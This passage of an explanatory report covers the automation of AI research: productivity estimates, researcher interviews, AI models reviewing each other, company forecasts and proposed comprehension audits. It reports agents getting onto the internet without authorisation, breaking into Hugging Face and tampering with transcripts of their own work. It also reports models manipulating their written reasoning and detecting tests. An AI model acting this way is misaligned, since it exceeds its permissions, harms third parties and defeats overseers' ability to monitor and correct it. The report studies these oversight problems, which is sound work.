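Anthropic's models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if researchers' productivity rose fourfold over that period, as staff reported, it rose only about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is too high and conclude that the loop was not yet strong enough, though they expect the productivity gain per point to be rising. Adjusting for limited computing power with Greenblatt's formula would lower the 9% to about 5%.

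The threshold is at least as uncertain as the gain. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also cite a recent estimate of ten times. The higher estimate would lower the threshold to about 7%, which a gain of 9% would exceed. Research effort may also be growing faster than they assume, which would raise the threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months, but no company publishes how its research spending divides between staff, experiments and running AI.

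The loop could also be stronger in some parts of AI research than in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help more with work that is easy to check, such as making a model run faster, than with work that is hard to check, such as choosing a new architecture. If two processes each account for half of the computing cost and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total efficiency rises by a factor of only 1.8. Progress would then speed up briefly and stall until AI or people improved the part that is harder to check.

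## Arguments and forecasts: do the frictions disappear when AI works autonomously?

People had to learn each older research tool, connect it to existing work and check its output. An AI agent might do much of this itself.

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* that a capable enough AI would need very little integration. As the blog post *situational awareness is the ai acceleration thesis in one place* explains, he compared GPT-4 to a clever new employee five minutes after arrival, who has not read the documents, followed the message history or understood the code. An AI that could do those things would be more like a remote colleague than a tool, and companies already know how to take on remote colleagues. Aschenbrenner also thought that integrating weaker models takes so long that many companies would still be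 doing it when this AI arrived, so its economic effects could come as a jump.

AI companies face fewer obstacles to adopting AI than most organizations. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that AI will take over AI research before most other work. The work is mainly digital and often has clear measures of success. Automating it gives a company an edge over its competitors, and the company knows its own working methods better than an outside supplier would. It can also put an improved model to work on the next one almost immediately.

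By contrast, in *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) expect AI to take decades to transform the economy, because organisations are slow to change how they work and especially slow to rely on AI where mistakes are dangerous. In slides with the same title, Narayanan distinguishes new methods, such as language models, from the products people build with them. The gap between models and products is big, because tests of a model don't show whether a product is useful. He also distinguishes early adoption by individuals from the later stage of adaptation.

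Critics answer that people took up chatbots and coding tools very quickly. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that this is early adoption, which can be fast while adaptation stays slow. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so they don't mean that AI is unimportant. Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, compares their view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI soon automates AI research. The AI Futures Project, which wrote that scenario, responds in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that AI will start improving itself within two to ten years, and will become so capable that today's estimates of what it can't do will no longer matter.

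Both sides can be right about different organizations. A hospital may take years to approve a diagnostic system, while an AI company starts using a new model within a week. But the loop that the AI Futures Project expects has to start inside AI companies, so the disagreement is largely about whether the frictions disappear there.

### What AI researchers expected

Three sets of interviews show what AI researchers think about automating their work. Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, asked researchers which parts of their jobs AI could take over. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked how fast progress would be if AI had already taken over all of the work. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked about the path to full automation and its risks.

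| Study | Sample | Range of views |
|---|---|---|
| Owen | 8 researchers and engineers, half of whom had worked on large language models | Within five years, two expected agents to do much of the engineering, four expected better assistants, and two expected only a modest effect |
| Forethought | 5 current or former employees of leading AI companies, in March 2024 | Progress might be 2 to 20 times faster |
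| Field and colleagues | 25 researchers, 11 of them current or former staff of frontier AI companies and 9 academics, in August and September 2025 | Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation, while academics more often saw major obstacles |

The optimists in Owen's study have been right about engineering so far. They expected agents to write code and run experiments from plain-language descriptions. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published two years later, reports that the company's agents can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. One of Owen's interviewees had called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper limit. But all eight interviewees expected automation to concentrate on implementation rather than on forming hypotheses or interpreting results, and that forecast has held up better. High-level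 planning is still a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents write.

Forethought's scenario removed the frictions by assumption. It replaced each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much mental work. The interviewees still expected progress to be at most 20 times faster, mainly because experiments need computing power. They disagreed about how much choosing better experiments could make up for limited computing power. One said that people already choose well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Another thought that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, so AI researchers could gain a lot by picking more of those.

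Field and colleagues heard several explanations for the split between companies and universities. Company researchers said they had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, in which talk of an intelligence explosion can make a person look like a crackpot. Sceptics said that companies profit from exaggeration, and some company researchers acknowledged that believers are more likely to join companies. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so the reasons they gave are more informative than the proportions holding each view.

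### Agents that set themselves up

A coding agent can handle most of the integration work that held back earlier tools. Owen's interviewees said it was difficult to fit AI into a code environment but expected someone to solve the problem, and they appear to have been right, judging by OpenAI's records. Researchers there used to bring broken experiments to other teams' office hours. Attendance has fallen, and one team has stopped holding them, because agents are good at troubleshooting the company's internal systems. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher by agent usage was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at OpenAI's public prices, and agents were working 3.1 days for every day of human work.

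Some of the friction has moved from compatibility to permissions. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe how about 1,200 OpenAI agents, each supposed to work alone on a cybersecurity test, set up a shared message board, got onto the internet without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. When an agent can connect itself to anything, people have to design limits on what it may connect to. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It brought the service back with much tighter restrictions, and training by reinforcement learning fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows to fit the restrictions.

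Agents also lack knowledge that nobody has written down. One of Owen's interviewees spent much of the working day on problems in large computing clusters that no research paper would mention. Agents can learn some of this from logs and messages, and more once they run the clusters themselves, so this obstacle should shrink with use.

### One model checking another

People can't read as fast as thousands of agents can write. In *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, Lermen (2026) supposes 10,000 agents that each produce 1,000 tokens (roughly, word fragments) a second. They would write close to a trillion tokens a day, while 1,000 people reading full time would get through about 100 million words a day. Even if the agents produced a hundredth as much, those people could read only about 1% of it.

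So AI has to do most of the checking, and the value of that checking depends on whether the reviewer makes the same mistakes as the author. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 80 of 100 faulty changes. If the 20 misses are random, a second review catches 16 of them and a third leaves about one. But if 15 of the 20 come from a misunderstanding that every copy of the model shares, every copy will miss those 15. The first review catches 80 in both cases, so a company can't tell which case it is in from a high catch rate or from agreement among the reviewers.

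A company can reduce this risk with checks that fail in different ways, such as human-written tests, a model from another developer, or close human inspection of a random sample. Machine-checked proof is the extreme example, but most AI research has no equivalent, because a program that runs without errors may still answer the wrong question.

Some of the errors may also be deliberate. Chan, Winter and colleagues report that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to tamper with the transcripts of their own work. Lermen points out that automated oversight needs an overseer that is reliable and aligned with human aims, and that building one is among the unsolved problems that automated research is supposed to help with.

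AI review is therefore likely to make checking for ordinary bugs much less work, and a missed bug of this kind does limited harm and usually shows up later. AI is a weaker replacement for human reviewers when a whole family of models could share the fault.

### Whether trust carries over

Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, says that delegation requires confidence in someone's skill and confidence that they will follow your intentions when working alone. For people, both come mostly from a track record.

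An agent can build a track record much faster than a person. If it completes n tasks without a serious failure, its failure rate on tasks of that kind is probably below about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 tasks therefore takes about 3,000 tasks without a serious failure, which a large research organisation could collect in days. But someone has to check that none of the 3,000 had a serious failure, so building trust this quickly depends on verification. The record also covers only the kind of work it comes from, so fixing 3,000 bugs shows little about how an agent would run a three-month training project.

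The record also covers only one model, and companies replace their models every few months. In *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist writes that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI can rely less than before on its main method of checking alignment, which is to read the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning and are better at manipulating what they do write, so OpenAI may have less evidence for trusting Astra even if it deserves more trust than Sol.

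Good behaviour in tests may not predict how a model behaves elsewhere if it can detect that it is being tested. Lermen cites an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in which probes of the model's internal activity found signs of this awareness in 29% of transcripts, while the model's output mentioned it in about 1%.

Many researchers have not waited for better evidence. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes an OpenAI researcher, writing under the name roon, who says that people there now have to ask one copy of Astra to read what another has written, whereas they were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. Another OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, reports barely looking at raw code any more. These are only two people, but their accounts fit what Lermen calls complacency,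 in which people stop double-checking after the first few results check out. In the experiments on algorithm aversion, people gave up on a good model because they saw it make mistakes. Researchers who no longer read an agent's work won't see many of its mistakes, so too much trust is now a more likely danger for AI companies than too little.

### When the developer is also the user

Researchers at AI companies don't have to persuade a funder or a hiring committee that using AI is respectable. In 12 of the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers said that companies might keep their best research models private to preserve a competitive advantage. One researcher estimated that $100,000 of computing power might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries. If that is right, a company that didn't use its own tool would pay ten times as much for the same work.

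The incentives for individual researchers are more mixed. Six interviewees said people might lose their jobs or their relevance. Researchers may also need to do some of the work themselves to understand it. One of Owen's interviewees argued that when something has never been done before, writing the code and noticing every decision is part of doing good research. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers learned a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well and were not significantly faster on average.

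Competition discourages this kind of learning because rivals can see how quickly a company releases models but not how well its staff understand them. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI can run the whole research cycle, "the human will become the bottleneck", and companies will try to remove people from the cycle. Weak incentives slowed the use of proof assistants, but AI companies have such strong incentives to use AI that they neglect checking.

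### Experiments with scores and choices of direction

Agents improve fastest where an experiment produces a clear score soon after it starts. In one test Clark cites, Claude models rewrite a small training program to run faster. The average speed-up rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026, while a person would need four to eight hours to reach 4 times. In another test, agents train a small model further to improve its results on standard benchmarks. By April 2026 the best agents scored 25–28%, compared with 51% for the versions made by the models' developers. A clear score lets an agent try again and keep what works, though it evidently doesn't make every task equally easy.

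Choosing a research direction provides much less feedback than running short experiments. An agent can run an hour-long experiment thousands of times a year. If it takes six months to find out whether a direction was good, a researcher gets two results a year, and even those are ambiguous because a good idea can fail if it is carried out badly. Agents could pursue many directions at once, but each would need its own computing power. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that a large training run alone can take three months or more.

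Fifteen of the researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues distinguished between carrying out research and having ideas for it, and they often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that AI can already produce plenty of ideas and that the real difficulty is telling the good ones from the bad. One doctoral student said that most ideas are mediocre and a few are enormously valuable, and that even experts with decades of experience struggle to recognise the valuable ones in advance.

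This limit may be less firm than it sounds. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite research in which AI systems were better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which ideas would work. Clark adds that AI research may not need many brilliant ideas, because the field mostly advances when people make a working system larger, see what breaks and fix it. If that is right, agents that only do the engineering could keep AI improving, though more slowly than agents that also have new ideas.

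Automated research could also favor improvements that are easy to measure. Lermen argues that it would raise models' capabilities faster than it makes them safe, because performance is easy to score, while honesty and willingness to accept correction are hard to define, let alone measure. Pachocki likewise writes that current training methods generally improve what is easy to measure faster than what isn't.

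### Forecasts from inside the companies

In October 2025, OpenAI set goals of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by 2028 (Harvey, 2025, *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*). In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the first goal, by its own measurements, and gave March 2028 as the date for the second. "Intern" is a fair description, because in the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

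Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in May 2026 that there was a better than 60% chance of AI research with no human involvement by the end of 2028. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* also gives Clark's 30% estimate for 2027. Much of the case rests on growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete half of the time, from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in early 2026, measured by how long the tasks take a person.

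Axios' *Behind the Curtain* calls Anthropic's public warnings partly a "positioning play", since the company has built its brand on being responsible. Both companies also need investors to believe their products will keep improving. These incentives are a reason to discount the dates somewhat, but METR's outside assessment of Anthropic found that progress there had accelerated.

Clark's forecast is about capability, specifically a system that could plausibly build its own successor. A company might have such a system for some time before letting it do so unsupervised. Pachocki comes closer to forecasting adoption. In the September 2026 essay, Pachocki expresses a strong expectation that progress could continue at its recent speed until AI systems largely drive their own development, but also predicts that "confidence in monitoring" will increasingly hold progress back. So one of the people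 best placed to see the frictions disappear expects a form of verification to become the main one. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point about safety, although Pachocki expects much faster progress than they do.

### Friction kept on purpose

Companies deliberately keep some frictions that protect people from mistakes. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. After the Hugging Face incident, it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release.

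OpenAI's later restriction on Astra shows how hard it is to slow research by limiting one part of it. On 7 August, OpenAI confined Astra to more secure computers after early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for this type of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but researchers moved to other models, which made up for about 85% of the drop. The restriction may still have contained a risky model, as intended, but it hardly reduced the total amount of training.

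Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share minimum safety standards, and wants governments or outside auditors to enforce those standards. Chan, Winter and colleagues, who include Pachocki and Clark, suggest that policymakers consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. They also suggest placing auditors inside AI companies, as the US nuclear regulator does at power plants. They warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except one it favours.

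Under a voluntary White House accord from September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December (Reuters, 2026, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Bodkin and colleagues add that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised independent evaluators access similar to an employee's.

The researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues disagreed about "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments, but almost all favoured more transparency. One objection to red lines was that a precise threshold, such as a benchmark score, gradually stops tracking the danger it is meant to detect, while a vague one is impossible to enforce.

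### Auditing what people understand

In October 2026, Bodkin and colleagues proposed comprehension audits to try to set a threshold closer to the danger. Auditors from outside the company pick a piece of research, such as a change to how the company trains a model, and question the people responsible in a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes. Those people have to explain what the change does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail, and they cannot use AI to produce their answers. Whoever directed the work and accepted the results is responsible, whether one person or hundreds of agents did it. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole field lacks that knowledge.

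If the team fails, the company has to hold back every system that depends on the work until the team understands it. A unit that fails repeatedly loses permission to release anything. Individuals face no penalty, which gives them less reason to bluff, and short notice leaves them little time to cram.

The auditors need only a sample. If nobody properly understands a fraction f of a company's research, the chance that n random audits find at least one failure is

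1 − (1 − f)^n

If f is 25%, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. But 17 audits find nothing about 42% of the time if f is 5%, and it takes 90 audits to reach 99%. Random audits are good at detecting a widespread loss of understanding but can easily miss a single badly understood project. To catch one, auditors would have to target the most important or suspicious work.

Bodkin and colleagues checked whether human attention is declining by examining public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before coding agents were common, with the three quarters up to June 2026.

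| Group of code changes | Share with a human review | Human comments per 1,000 lines by June 2026 (early 2024 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No detected AI use | About 80% throughout | 46 |
| Detected AI use | Typically 8 points lower | 36 |
| Accounts that submit changes in bulk | From about 50% to below 30% | Much lower than in the other groups |

The table is less alarming than it looks. The 8-point gap disappears when the analysis weights contributors instead of individual changes, and in projects that were active throughout, the review rate for bulk accounts fell only to about 40%. The amount of code from a typical regular contributor also nearly tripled. If reviewers wrote the same number of comments on three times as much code, comments per line would fall to about a third, even though reviewers paid as much attention overall. But each line would still get less attention, and that makes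 the code less likely to be understood. The detected share of AI-assisted changes, 17% by the end, is a minimum, so the first group probably contains AI-written code too. Public projects may also differ from the private code of leading AI companies, which Bodkin and colleagues most want audited.

The meetings themselves would take little time. If four people attend each one, 17 audits take about 100 hours of staff time a quarter, plus the auditors' preparation. Researchers would spend more time on the understanding itself, and by Amdahl's law, those hours limit how much agents can speed up their work. A company that took the audits seriously would therefore give up some of the speed it bought the agents for.

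Defenders of full automation can object that requiring human understanding is wasteful if AI reviewers do the job better. Bodkin and colleagues reply that nobody has yet shown AI review to be adequate on its own, and that the requirement should stay until someone makes a strong case for safety without it. They note that even groups working towards research without human inspection describe safety as an open problem. This puts the burden of proof on the companies, which is reasonable while the errors that models share are so hard to measure. It would be less reasonable if independent tests showed that AI reviewers find nearly all the errors people find and reliably catch the ones people miss.

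The objection about competitive pressure is harder to answer. A company that delays a release because its staff can't explain it loses time to rivals that don't require an explanation, and auditors who depend on the company for access or income may hesitate to fail anyone. Bodkin and colleagues argue that companies also compete on safety and have their own reasons to fear losing track of what they build, but they still consider rules that bind every competitor the strongest protection. Such rules need enforcement, and one company researcher told Field and colleagues that getting people to verify that they were following the rules would be "a nightmare".

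No frontier company has tried comprehension audits yet. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot in which a failed audit would not restrict development or use. The pilot would show how often teams can't explain their own work, but not whether a company would hold back an important model because of a failed audit.
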